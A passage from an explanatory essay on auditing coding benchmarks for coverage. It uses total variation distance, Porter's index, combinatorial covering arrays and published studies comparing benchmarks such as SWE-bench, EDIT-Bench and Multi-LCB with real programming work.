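The usual way to compare a suite with a reference distribution is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ (|s₁ − r₁| + |s₂ − r₂| + … + |sₙ − rₙ|)

Each s is a variant's share of the suite, and each r is its share in the reference distribution. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the suite and the reference have no variant in common. A distance of 0.2 means that 20% of the items would have to move to other variants to match the reference. The formula halves the sum because every misplaced item counts twice, once as an excess in one variant and once as a shortage in another.

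Porter's alignment index, named after the education researcher Andrew Porter, is one minus this distance. It measures overlap, so higher is better.

The following invented example compares one suite of 100 items with the work of two teams. Shares are percentages.

| Language | Suite | Data-science team | Cloud team | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 60 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| JavaScript | 20 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
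| Java | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Go | 5 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| C++ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| **Distance from suite** | | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| **Porter's index** | | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

For the data-science team, the suite has 10 percentage points too little Python and 5 points too much each of JavaScript and Java. These differences total 20 points, half of which is 10 points, or 0.10. The same suite is a poor match for the cloud team, which mostly writes Go.

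The gap between the suite's most common and least common languages is 55 points for both teams, so neither team can use it to judge whether the suite is suitable. Making the suite perfectly even would move it somewhat closer to the cloud team's work (from 0.55 to 0.40) but much further from the data-science team's (from 0.10 to 0.50).

Porter designed his index to compare tests, official standards and teaching. As Martone and Sireci describe, specialists sort each test item by topic and by the kind of thinking it requires, from memorising to proving. Teachers estimate how they divide their time among the same categories. In a study of six states, the average index between a state's teaching and its own test ranged from 0.23 for eighth-grade science to 0.42 for fourth-grade mathematics.

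Those values look low, but the index has no pass mark and is more useful for comparisons. In the six-state study, states' tests matched other states' standards about as well as their own, though one would expect a closer match to their own. A single index value wouldn't have shown this.

Splitting a category can increase the distance but never reduce it. For example, half the items in both a suite and a reference distribution might be in the category "JavaScript or TypeScript". If those items are all JavaScript in the suite but all TypeScript in the reference, splitting the category raises the distance from 0 to 0.5. Comparisons between suites are therefore fair only if the suites are measured with the same categories.

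### Benchmarks compared with real coding work

Two audits from 2026 compared coding benchmarks with records of what programmers and their AI tools do.

In *Edit, But Verify*, Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) studied code editing, in which a model changes existing code according to a written instruction. They searched a catalogue of 180 code benchmarks, plus one they found themselves, for benchmarks that cover editing in general and use instructions written by people. Only two qualified, with 213 problems in total: CanItEdit has 105 hand-written problems, and EDIT-Bench has 108 from real requests.

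The reference distributions came from three sources. Copilot Arena, a tool that offers programmers code suggestions from different models, supplied data on languages and types of software. AIDev, a collection of GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes), supplied data on the types of edit that people and AI agents make. GitHub's annual report supplied more data on languages. An LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the benchmark problems into matching categories.

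About 95% of the 213 problems are in Python (all of CanItEdit and 89.8% of EDIT-Bench), and the rest are in JavaScript. Python makes up about 20–30% of real activity, so the distance between the benchmarks' language mix and any reference based on real activity is at least 0.65. Neither benchmark has any TypeScript, which is now the most-used language on GitHub, or any Java, C#, Go or Rust.

The benchmarks also cover types of edit unevenly. New features and bug fixes make up 78.7% of EDIT-Bench and 85.7% of CanItEdit. Neither benchmark has any problems about documentation, build settings, automated checks or routine maintenance, which together account for 31.4% of human pull requests. (The abstract lists testing among the missing types, but each benchmark has two problems about writing tests.) Documentation problems are probably missing partly because both benchmarks score answers by running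 tests on the code, and rewriting a user guide doesn't affect how a program runs.

The two benchmarks overrepresent different types of software relative to activity in Copilot Arena. Algorithm problems make up 68.6% of CanItEdit but 18% of Copilot Arena, while AI and machine learning make up 36.1% of EDIT-Bench but 7% of Copilot Arena. Web pages and the server software behind them account for 46% of Copilot Arena, 24.1% of EDIT-Bench and none of CanItEdit. Calculated from the published shares, the distance from Copilot Arena is about 0.60 for CanItEdit and between 0.34 and 0.43 for EDIT-Bench.

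It's surprising that EDIT-Bench isn't closer, because its problems came from Copilot Arena users. One reason may be that Copilot Arena's published shares describe code completions, where the tool continues what the programmer is typing, and people may want completions and edits in different kinds of projects. Some of the excess comes from repetition, since 11 of the 108 problems use the same program for loading a set of images. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur call their reference distributions the best available proxies, "not exact targets". That caution matters more for the types of software than for languages, because the gap in languages is too large for a somewhat different reference to close.

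Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur also checked whether the problems' tests could distinguish good edits from bad ones. The median EDIT-Bench problem has four tests, compared with 13 in CanItEdit, and 14 EDIT-Bench problems have only one. In 39 of the 91 EDIT-Bench problems they could check, the tests ran less than three-quarters of the edited lines. In 23 of those 39, the tests wouldn't detect changes to code the model was supposed to leave alone. Low coverage of the edited lines isn't always a mistake, because some tests inspect the text of the code or only its output, and they judged just four of the 39 sets of tests to be plainly inadequate.

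Other tests reject correct answers. EDIT-Bench has 15 problems that none of 40 models solved, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur attribute 11 of these failures to the benchmark. One test requires 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, although the sum is 7. Such a problem adds to the count for its variant but provides no evidence about a model, so an auditor should remove broken problems before calculating shares.

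Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, studied coding agents, which can carry out longer tasks by editing files and running commands. They sampled about 20,000 sessions from one stream of traffic in June and July 2026 and compared the 14,603 that involved code with 1,531 items from three versions of SWE-bench, a popular benchmark in which agents resolve issues reported in real software projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the sessions by type of task, usage scenario, technical domain and the user's role, with a broad and a specific label for both task and domain. The SWE-bench items received labels from the same list.

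Bug fixing makes up 67.4% of the SWE-bench items but only 13.8% of the real sessions with a task label. The next table gives the total variation distance from the real sessions to SWE-bench and to 300 sessions that Shi and colleagues selected as candidates for a new benchmark.

| What the labels describe | SWE-bench | 300 selected sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task, broad | 0.724 | 0.012 |
| Type of task, specific | 0.788 | 0.019 |
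| Usage scenario | 0.572 | 0.022 |
| Technical domain, broad | 0.229 | 0.007 |
| Technical domain, specific | 0.532 | 0.023 |
| User's role | 0.249 | 0.006 |

SWE-bench is fairly close to real use in its broad technical domains and users' roles, but far from it in its specific tasks. Some of the difference between rows comes from how finely each row's categories are divided, since the distance for technical domain more than doubles when its broad categories are split.

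The two distances for type of task are probably too high. Only 7,590 of the 14,603 sessions have a task label, and the calculation seems to treat "no label" as a category, which SWE-bench lacks. All SWE-bench items are programming tasks, compared with 53.1% of the labelled sessions, so the broad distance would be 0.47 if only labelled sessions were counted. Including the unlabelled sessions reduces programming's share to 27.6% and gives the published 0.724. The mismatch is still large without them, because bug fixing alone puts the distance for specific tasks at 0.54 or more.

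The low distances for the 300 selected sessions show that the selection method worked. Shi and colleagues gave each category a quota based on its share of the real sessions, then repeatedly added the session that did most to fill the remaining quotas. They tried to preserve the shares when reducing the set to the final 129 tasks, but they also removed trivial edits, simple lookups and requests that they couldn't recreate. Real users make many trivial requests, so a benchmark that strictly matched use would include them, even though they do little to separate good models from better ones.

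SWE-bench is meant to test whether an agent can resolve reported issues in software projects. Its distance from real use doesn't matter much for claims about that ability, but it matters a lot if someone uses the score to claim that an agent is good at the work people give to coding agents.

### Presence and proportion

Coverage can mean that a variant has at least one item (presence) or that it has a suitable share of the items (proportion). As Martone and Sireci point out, a suite can do well on either one and badly on the other. An all-Python suite gets a perfect score on Webb's index despite omitting every other language, and a suite that includes every language can still be nearly all Python.

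Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured both. They compared 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O*NET, a US government database of occupations. O*NET groups occupations into 23 work domains, such as management or law, and lists 41 general work activities, such as getting information, which Wang and colleagues call skills. They used GPT-5 to match a sample of the tasks to domains and skills, and people who checked some of the matches agreed with about 90% of them.

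If a domain or skill counts as covered when it appears at all, the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills, which is consistent with 13 of 23 domains and 35 of 41 skills. Skill coverage is higher because one task can involve several skills. For example, preparing a budget requires getting information, analysing it and working with a computer, but it may belong to only one domain.

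Proportion gives a much less favourable picture. Most of the effort goes into the computing and mathematics domain, which has 7.6% of US employment. Other fields have little coverage even though much of their work happens on computers:

| Domain | Share of its tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
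| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

All three domains appear in the examples, but only 0.3% of the examples involve legal work, so a reader would learn little from them about whether agents can do it.

The exact percentages depend on how Wang and colleagues sampled the larger benchmarks. They added tasks until further ones brought in few new domains or skills. This is a sensible way to find which domains and skills appear, but it can distort their proportions. They cut one benchmark from 20,020 tasks to 860 and kept all 54 tasks in another, which gives the smaller benchmark much more weight than its size would. Programming would probably still dominate under a different sampling method, but a figure such as 0.3% might change.

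Even whether a variant appears at all depends on the rule for matching items to variants. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, matched 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 work activities and found none for physical and managerial activities. Hudson used a different set of benchmarks from Wang and colleagues and classified each by what it primarily measures, whereas Wang and colleagues counted every activity a task involved. A task about scheduling a meeting might count as coordinating other people's work under Wang and colleagues' rule but not under Hudson's.

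Hudson, who works at an Australian bank, wanted to compare models for banking, so the work activities feed into scores for 38 areas of a bank's business. This is a good example of starting from a stated use. However, a benchmark's weight in these scores depends partly on how many recent models have a reported result on it. A specialised test of regulatory compliance could therefore have little influence despite being highly relevant to a bank. Hudson acknowledges this limitation.

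### Objections to matching use

Present use partly reflects what models already do well. If a model writes poor Go, Go programmers may stop asking it for help. A benchmark that matched the model's usage logs would then include little Go, and the model's developers would have less reason to improve its Go.

In *SWE-JOURNEY*, models passed on average over 75% of the tests for requested features when working with simulated software architects, but under 25% with simulated users who can't program. Each simulated user has a confidence score, and the session ends if the score reaches zero, which Deng and colleagues compare to switching to another product. If real people quit in the same way, usage logs will undercount the users whom models serve worst.

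The AIDev data might show a similar effect. Documentation, build settings, automated checks and maintenance make up 31.4% of pull requests by people but 19.8% of those by AI agents. A benchmark that matched agents' current work would need fewer of these tasks than one that matched human work. We can't tell from these figures whether agents are worse at these tasks or people prefer to do them themselves.

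An auditor can avoid much of this circularity by using a reference that doesn't depend on AI use, such as human pull requests or employment. But employment includes work that nobody would give to a language model, and it counts all jobs equally. Wang and colleagues therefore separate digital from physical work and also weight jobs by pay, which makes the neglect of management look worse. They accept that better programming could help people in many other fields, which is a reason to give programming more coverage than its share of employment would suggest, but they respond that general programming benchmarks miss much of what is specific to those fields.

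Current use is the right standard for some claims, despite the circularity. A company that wants to know how well a model will serve its existing customers should use a benchmark whose mix of tasks matches what those customers ask for.

Another objection is that logs usually come from one product, whose users may be unusual. Shi and colleagues say that their benchmark reflects "a specific traffic population". This matters less when the distance is large, because of a property of total variation distance called the triangle inequality. If s is the suite and a and b are two reference distributions, then:

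|TV(s, a) − TV(s, b)| ≤ TV(a, b)

Changing the reference can't change a suite's distance by more than the distance between the two references. SWE-bench's distance from the sampled traffic is 0.57 for usage scenarios, so it could be within 0.10 of another product's traffic only if the two products' traffic differed by at least 0.47. A small distance from one product's traffic doesn't imply a small distance from another's. If the traffic of two products differs by 0.20, a suite with a distance of 0.02 from the first could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.22 from the second. An auditor with several sets of logs should report the distance from each one.

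Use also changes. TypeScript became GitHub's most-used language only in August 2025, so a suite that matched the languages of a few years ago would now be out of date. Shi and colleagues designed their method so they can repeat it with new sessions. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur suggest reserving part of a benchmark for new kinds of work, such as building software around AI agents, and updating it regularly. However, changing the shares can change a model's score even if the model stays the same, so developers would need to run older models on the new version before comparing them with newer ones.

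The most serious objection is that rare variants may matter most. Security flaws make up 5% of the bugs in the debugging example but half of the total cost. A 200-item suite with bugs in proportion to use would contain ten security flaws, too few to distinguish a model that fixes half of all security flaws from one that fixes three-quarters.

One response is to weight by cost, as in the importance row of the first table. But costs are hard to estimate, and the result can depend heavily on them. If a security flaw costs 10 times as much as a syntax error instead of 40, its share falls from 50% to 20%.

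A better response is to choose the number of items of each type separately from that type's weight in the score. If security flaws made up 5% of the suite, the company would need 1,920 items to include the 96 security flaws required for an estimate accurate to within ten percentage points. It could instead collect 96 items for each of the three types of error, 288 in total, and report the three results separately. Anyone who wants a single score can then average them with weights of 60%, 35% and 5%, or with whatever weights suit their use. The company should still report the result for security flaws next to that average, because the average could easily hide a low result.

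## One facet at a time or combinations of facets

A debugging suite with 96 syntax errors, 96 logic errors and 96 security flaws covers the three types evenly. But if all the security flaws are in C++ programs, the result for that part of the suite is of little use to a Python programmer. An audit of error types alone wouldn't reveal this, and an audit of languages alone might not either, because the syntax and logic errors could supply plenty of Python items. The auditor has to look at both facets together.

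Diddee and colleagues vary one facet at a time, so covering six languages takes only six searches. The searches differ only in the language they name, which makes the results easy to interpret. If Go items are scarce, for example, a benchmark builder knows to write more of them. Short queries also suit the search tool, BenchBrowser. Its precision was lower for applications than for skills, and Diddee and colleagues suggest this is because application queries often combine several requirements, such as a subject, a user's role and a format, while benchmark items may meet only some of them.

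### Even totals and empty combinations

This invented suite has 30 items:

| | Write a function | Fix a bug | Write tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C++ | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The suite has ten items for each language and ten for each type of task, but six of the nine combinations of language and task type have no items. For example, no item tests whether a model can write a function in Go. The total variation distance from equal shares is 0 for both languages and task types, but 0.67 for the nine combinations.

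Whether an audit of programming languages reveals a coverage gap depends on how the query is worded. Searches for "Go", "Python" and "C++" each find ten items. A search for "write a function in Go" finds none, while the same search with Python finds ten.

Less extreme suites have the same problem. Here are some invented counts for two coding tasks:

| | Write a function | Fix a memory leak |
|---|---|---|
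| Python | 60 | 1 |
| C++ | 10 | 9 |
| Go | 2 | 2 |

In this suite, Python has six times as many items as C++ for writing functions, but C++ has nine times as many as Python for memory leaks, so the spread across languages depends on the capability. Diddee and colleagues measured the language spread only for "write a function", and they searched for types of error without naming a language. Their figures therefore don't show how many items on C++ memory leaks the benchmarks contain, or whether Go is as poorly covered for debugging as for writing functions.

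An empty combination matters partly because a model's results on each facet separately can be a poor guide to its results on both together, as Wan and Wang (2026) show in *M³-Test*. They tested four models on 1,500 questions about images, using all 400 combinations of 20 altered versions of each image (blurred or darkened, for example) and 20 altered versions of each question (with typing errors, for example). One model correctly answered "black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question had some garbled characters, but answered "brown" when both happened at once.

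Of the questions that the two strongest models answered correctly under each change alone, they got 26% and 29% wrong under at least one combination. These rates are high partly because 400 tests give a model many chances to fail, and only about 0.5% of the individual combination tests ended in failure. About 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests, so most weren't random. Typing errors and blur are different from programming languages and task types, so the percentages don't carry over to coding benchmarks.

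### How many combinations there are

Suppose code-generation tasks have four facets (language, size, starting point and subject), each with five variants. Testing every combination would mean testing 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 of them. An auditor who starts from one baseline, such as a short Python function written from scratch for a data-analysis task, and changes one facet at a time needs to test only 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 combinations.

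Software testers use pairwise coverage as a compromise between varying one setting at a time and testing every combination. A program may crash only with a certain browser on a certain operating system, so testers try every pair of settings at least once. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013) note that the number of additional faults drops rapidly once combinations involve more than two settings.

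Four facets form six pairs (language and size, language and subject, and so on), and each pair of facets has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of variants, which makes 150 in total. One item has one variant of each facet, so it covers six of the 150. Covering all 150 therefore takes at least 150/6 = 25 items, and 25 are enough if the tester chooses them well.

One way to choose the combinations is to number each facet's variants from 0 to 4 and combine every variant *a* of the first facet with every variant *b* of the second, which gives 25 combinations. The third facet is then *a* + *b* and the fourth is *a* + 2*b*, subtracting 5 from each until it is below 5. If *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, for example, the third facet is 2 and the fourth is 1. Any two of the four numbers determine the other two, so no pair of variants appears twice, and the 25 combinations cover all 150 pairs. Testers call a set like this a covering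 array.

Kuhn and colleagues give formulas for what simpler methods cover. With four facets of five variants, they come to:

| Method | Combinations | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, as in the 30-item suite | 5 | 30 (20%) |
| One facet at a time from a baseline | 17 | 54 (36%) |
| Covering array | 25 | 150 (100%) |
| Every combination | 625 | 150 (100%) |

The baseline covers six pairs, and each of the 16 changes adds three more, because the changed variant is paired with each of the three facets that stayed the same. The other 96 pairs each involve two departures from the baseline, such as a large project in Go, so changing one facet at a time never covers them.

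Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of each change as four factors, which gave 625 combinations. They built covering arrays of 25 tests, which covered every pair of factor values but left most combinations untested. For the two strongest models, the arrays found on average only 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% and 68% with the same number of tests.

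### Combinations in tests of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, changed its response when they reordered the answers in multiple-choice questions. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six well-chosen orders are enough to put any three answers in every order relative to one another. Using these six, they found many questions on which the model's response changed.

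*STELLAR* (2026) generates tests for applications built on language models. It has too many features to cover every combination, so one of the methods it uses for comparison covers combinations of four features at a time. Both projects create new tests, whereas an auditor wants to know what an existing suite contains.

*RACC* (2026) is closer to an audit, because it measures how many pairs of safety-related concepts a test suite covers. But it identifies the concepts from the internal activity of a model processing the tests. A facet audit needs categories that someone choosing a model would recognise, such as Go and memory leaks.

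### Why an audit differs from an experiment

Statisticians have long objected to changing one factor at a time. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, promoted factorial designs, which vary several factors together. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of university lecture notes, explains the objection with a farming example. If a researcher settles on a fertiliser and only then compares types of corn, the experiment can't show that some types respond better than others to a different fertiliser.

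Factorial designs also need fewer observations. Suppose a tester wants to know how much worse a model does in Go than in Python, and how much worse it does with existing code than from scratch. Changing one facet at a time takes 30 items, with ten each for Python from scratch, Go from scratch and Python with existing code. A factorial design with five items in each of the four combinations takes only 20. Each comparison is still ten against ten, because every item counts towards both. The factorial design also gives a rough indication of whether existing code lowers performance more in Go than in Python.

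An audit gains little from this efficiency because it counts existing items and doesn't run a model. Covering arrays don't reduce the number of searches either. One new test item can check six pairs, but a failed search for a four-part combination doesn't show that any of its six pairs is missing. The suite may have no large Go project that starts from scratch and analyses data, yet have several other large Go projects. Checking all 150 pairs by search would therefore take 150 queries.

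It is often easier to label every item once for each facet and then count the combinations. For 1,000 items and four facets with five values each, that takes 4,000 labels, which give the counts for all 150 pairs of values and all 625 full combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, recommend much the same for software, using a table with a row for each test and a column for each setting. They applied it to 7,489 spacecraft software tests that weren't designed to cover combinations. For 82% of the pairs of settings, the tests included every possible pair of values. A large test suite can therefore cover most pairs by accident, but most of these settings had only two values, which makes full coverage much easier than it would be with five or six languages.

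Experimenters and auditors also differ in how much they can prevent confounding, which occurs when two things vary together so that their effects are hard to separate. An experimenter can prevent much of it by choosing which conditions to combine, but an auditor has to take the items as they are. For example, the Go items in a suite may also be harder than the Python items, or have a different format.

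For example, suppose a model solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, whatever the language. If 75 of 100 Python items are easy but only 5 of 20 Go items are, the model scores 70% in Python and 50% in Go. The 20-point gap comes entirely from difficulty. Comparing the languages separately on easy and hard items would reveal this, provided that each language has enough of both. The diagonal suite doesn't allow such a comparison. If a model did badly on the suite's Go items, the reason could be either Go or writing tests.

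The collection that Diddee and colleagues searched probably has some confounding of this kind. Many of its Python items come from HumanEval, which scores code by running tests. Any Go items probably come from mixed collections of user requests, which often score a model by how frequently a judge prefers its answer to another model's. Diddee and colleagues found that differences in format and scoring were one reason items on the same subject could rank models differently. These differences make scores on the Go items hard to compare with the Python scores, though they don't affect the count of Go items.

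### The case for single facets

Combinations of facets soon have too few items each to measure. A set of 1,000 items spread over 625 combinations has fewer than two items per combination. A reasonably precise pass rate needs 96 items per combination, or 60,000 in total.

Checking a single facet can also be enough to establish a gap. If a suite has no Go items, every combination that includes Go is empty and needs no further search. If it has 25 Go items, no combination that includes Go can have more than 25. An even spread across one facet doesn't establish that its combinations are covered, so crossing the facets is most useful for variants that seem well covered on their own.

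Changing one thing at a time can work well even in experiments. In a comparison cited by Kuhn and colleagues, which used five programs with 128 planted faults, changing one setting at a time from a baseline found as many faults as pairwise testing with fewer tests, though the two methods tended to find different types of fault. Diagonal testing found the fewest. *How One-Factor-at-a-Time Experimentation Can Lead to Greater Improvements…* reports that one-at-a-time engineering experiments sometimes find better designs on average than orthogonal arrays, a balanced kind of covering array. But an auditor may need to know which pairs of factors are missing from a benchmark, while an engineer can look for a better design without knowing how every pair behaves.

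### Screening first, then crossing a few facets

A sensible compromise is to check each facet alone, leaving the others open, and then cross the two or three that matter most. With four facets of five variants each, the first stage takes 20 searches. Crossing two facets takes another 25.

It would be a mistake to cross only the facets that look uneven in the first stage, because in the diagonal suite neither facet would look uneven, so neither would be crossed. *interaction effects* (2022), a statistics blog post, describes a similar two-stage plan for experiments, in which only the factor that made a difference goes forward to the second stage. The post acknowledges that this plan assumes the rejected factors have no important interactions with later factors, which may be wrong.

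The auditor should therefore choose which facets to combine based partly on knowledge of the subject and the intended claim. Language and type of error are worth crossing because memory management differs so much between C++ and Python. A company that wants a model to maintain old Java systems should cross language with starting point, even if each facet looks balanced on its own. Balancing several facets separately isn't enough. Shi and colleagues matched their benchmark to real use on six sets of labels, but close matches on each set don't guarantee a close match on their combinations.

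Some combinations can't occur, and these shouldn't count as gaps. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example with 36 combinations, of which only 34 are valid. A coding audit would exclude a device driver written in SQL. A combination that is merely rare should stay in the table, though its rarity is a reason to give it less weight.

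The table should give the number of items in each cell rather than a tick. A single item is weak evidence of a model's pass rate, whereas a single test can be enough to expose a fault in ordinary software, which usually fails the same way every time. Similarly, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that how often a combination appears in training data matters, not just whether it appears, because a model learns from repeated examples.

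Benchmark builders can avoid the problem by planning the combinations in advance. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do structural engineering, has 150 scenarios in three families, each with 25 prompts in English and 25 in Chinese. Researchers can therefore compare the two languages within each family, although 25 prompts per language are too few to detect small differences.

With more facets, a builder could write 20 items for each of the 25 combinations in the covering array. Each variant would appear in 100 of the 500 items, enough to estimate its pass rate to within about ten points. Every pair of variants from different facets would share 20 items, so each language would appear equally often with every size, starting point and subject.

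## When a large spread undermines a score

Almost every suite covers some variants better than others, so an auditor needs to know when an imbalance makes the score misleading. Diddee and colleagues treat any large difference between variants as a sign of low content validity. It takes an argument with several premises to get from such a difference to a misleading score:

1. The variants belong to the capability that people take the score to measure.
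2. The coverage figures reflect the suite, not the search or the judge.
3. The score pools items from all the variants.
4. Models do better on some variants than on others.
5. Therefore, the score misstates the capability.

A suite that lacks content validity can still lead to a correct conclusion. If a model happens to be equally good at Python and Go, someone who reads an all-Python score as a measure of both will be right, even though the test didn't justify that reading.

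### From the claim to the score

Benchmark developers can reply that the missing variants were never part of the claim. That defends the benchmark, but it doesn't justify a company's decision to pick a model for writing Go code because of its score on HumanEval, which tests Python. Since validity depends on how people interpret a score, an auditor should write down the claim being audited before searching for missing variants.

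Search or judge errors may also make the coverage figures wrong. Such errors could explain small gaps, but the gap between Python and Go is too large for them to explain.

The premise that items are pooled into one score fits the BenchBrowser audit less well, because nobody reports a single score for its 70,000 items. They come from more than 20 suites with separate scores, so a gap in the whole collection doesn't directly distort any published score. It does limit each suite, since none can have more Go items than the collection does, but the share of Go items can differ between suites. If all the Go items were in one tiny suite, that suite's score would depend heavily on Go.

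Pooling can make a score more misleading when models haven't all taken the same test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Multi-SWE-bench* page ranks 82 AI systems on 2,078 software issues in eight programming languages, but it has results for only 33% of the system-issue pairs. Among the 12 sample issues shown on the page, systems built on the agent programs OpenHands, Agentless and SWE-agent appear only under the four from Python projects, while similarly named versions, such as MopenHands, appear only under the other eight.

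If the rest of the data follows that pattern, the ranking compares some systems' Python scores with other systems' scores in other languages. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes first with 57%, and no MopenHands entry is in the top 35. That could simply mean the Python issues were easier.

### How far off a score can be

Let q be a variant's weight in the score, w the weight it ought to have for the intended use, and s the model's success rate on it. The suite score is Σqs, the target score is Σws, and the difference between them is the distortion:

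distortion = Σ(q − w)s

If every item counts equally, q is the variant's share of the items. If someone instead averages the scores of a 100-item Python benchmark and a 20-item Go benchmark, each language has a weight of one half.

Suppose a suite is 90% Python and 10% Go, but a user's work is 30% Python and 70% Go. A model solves 80% of Python tasks and 60% of Go tasks.

suite score = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78

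target score = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66

The suite score is 12 points too high for this user.

There is a limit to how large the distortion can be. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so any excess weight on some variants equals the missing weight on others. That amount is the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets, which is 0.6 here. The worst case puts all the excess weight on the model's best variant and takes all the missing weight from its worst, so:

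|distortion| ≤ TV × (highest s − lowest s)

In the example, the limit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, which equals the distortion we found. With two variants, the distortion always reaches the limit. With more, it is usually smaller, because some of the misplaced weight falls on variants where the model scores between its best and worst.

An auditor can use the limit to decide whether a spread matters. If the TV is 0.6 and a buyer doesn't care about errors under 3 points, the spread can matter only if the model's best and worst variants are more than 5 points apart.

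The formula requires a success rate for every variant, so we can't calculate an exact target score when the suite has no items for one. If a model scores 80% on an all-Python suite and nobody has tested it on Go, its target score for the same user could be anywhere from 24% (if it fails every Go task) to 94% (if it solves them all). Only evidence from outside the suite can narrow that range.

### Two models that change places

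Here are two invented models on the same suite, for the same user:

| | Python | Go | Suite score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 40% | 80.5% | 53.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 79.0% | 73.0% |

Model A leads by 1.5 points on the suite, but model B is 19.5 points better for the user's work. Model A is the better choice only for someone whose work is at least 86% Python.

The order changes because A is 5 points ahead in Python but 30 points behind in Go. If every model did 20 points worse in Go than in Python, all the suite scores would be 12 points too high for this user, but the ranking would be correct. A large spread can therefore invalidate a claim about how often a model succeeds without affecting a claim about which model is better.

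### The case for one underlying ability

There is good reason to doubt that models' strengths differ much between variants. Kearns found a single dominant factor, apparently a proxy for model size, in scores on a large set of benchmark tasks. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that one component explained 95.25% of the variation in scores. If Go results followed Python results that closely, an all-Python test would rank models for Go almost as well as a Go test.

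But success rates can differ even when the correlation is strong. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower in Go, the correlation would still be perfect.

Correlations also look stronger when the models differ widely in ability. The cybersecurity study, for example, included both 8-billion-parameter models and GPT-5.4. Suppose models' Python scores run from 10% to 90% and their Go scores are always within 5 points of their Python scores. The correlation will be very high, yet a model that leads another by 3 points in Python could trail it by 7 in Go. Buyers usually choose between models of similar ability, and the general factor is least useful for telling those apart.

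Berriche and colleagues found two pairs of similar tasks where the models' rankings on one task barely agreed with their rankings on the other. They attribute this mostly to scoring rules, such as whether a task gives partial credit, so it isn't evidence that the models had different strengths. To show different strengths, researchers need to use the same problems in each variant and score them the same way.

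### The same problems in several languages

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, varied the programming language. They took problems from LiveCodeBench, a Python benchmark drawn from programming contests, and asked 24 openly available models to solve them in 12 languages. Every program reads its input as plain text and prints its answer, so the same tests work in every language. The main results use problems published from February to May 2025, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training.

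These are four of the models, with the percentage of problems that each solved on the first attempt, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Python | Java | Go | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 63.6 | 62.7 | 59.9 | 61.9 |

The bottom two models are less than a point apart in Python but 59 points apart in Rust. The top two each lead in six of the 12 languages. Qwen3's Python lead of 2.9 points is no larger than the variation between runs, but its deficits in Go and Rust are far larger.

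We can apply these scores to the earlier invented example of a suite and a cloud team. The suite was 60% Python, 20% JavaScript, 10% Java, 5% Go and 5% C++, while the team's work was 60% Go and 20% Python.

| Model | Suite score | Score for the cloud team |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 71.8 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.9 | 70.3 |

The suite puts Qwen3 slightly ahead, but GPT-OSS is clearly better for the team. The suite is equally unrepresentative for both models, with a TV of 0.55. It overstates Qwen3's score by more than 8 points but GPT-OSS's by only about half a point, because GPT-OSS does about equally well in all five languages.

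Some of the differences may have little to do with programming. Ivanova and colleagues warn that a model can fail by misreading the input format, and one of their results looks like an example. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 28.8% of the problems in TypeScript but only 6.3% in JavaScript. The languages are so similar that the model can hardly be competent in one and not the other. It more likely failed at reading input or at some other detail of the JavaScript setup.

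Other studies of older or smaller models also found large differences. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) tested nine open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters on 2,707 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, in 12 languages. Yi-Coder-9B was best in several common languages, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was especially strong in C# and TypeScript, and Gemma 2 27B led in Go and Scala. Of the failed submissions, 63.25% didn't compile, which suggests that the obstacle was often the language itself rather than the method for solving the problem.

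*PROBE* (2026) found the same order of languages for every model it tested: Python was easiest, then C++ and Java, then C, and Rust was hardest. The gap between Rust and the other languages was much larger for the smaller models. The ranking of models may still change from one language to another, since one model's score may drop far more in Rust than another's.

### Where the gaps have narrowed

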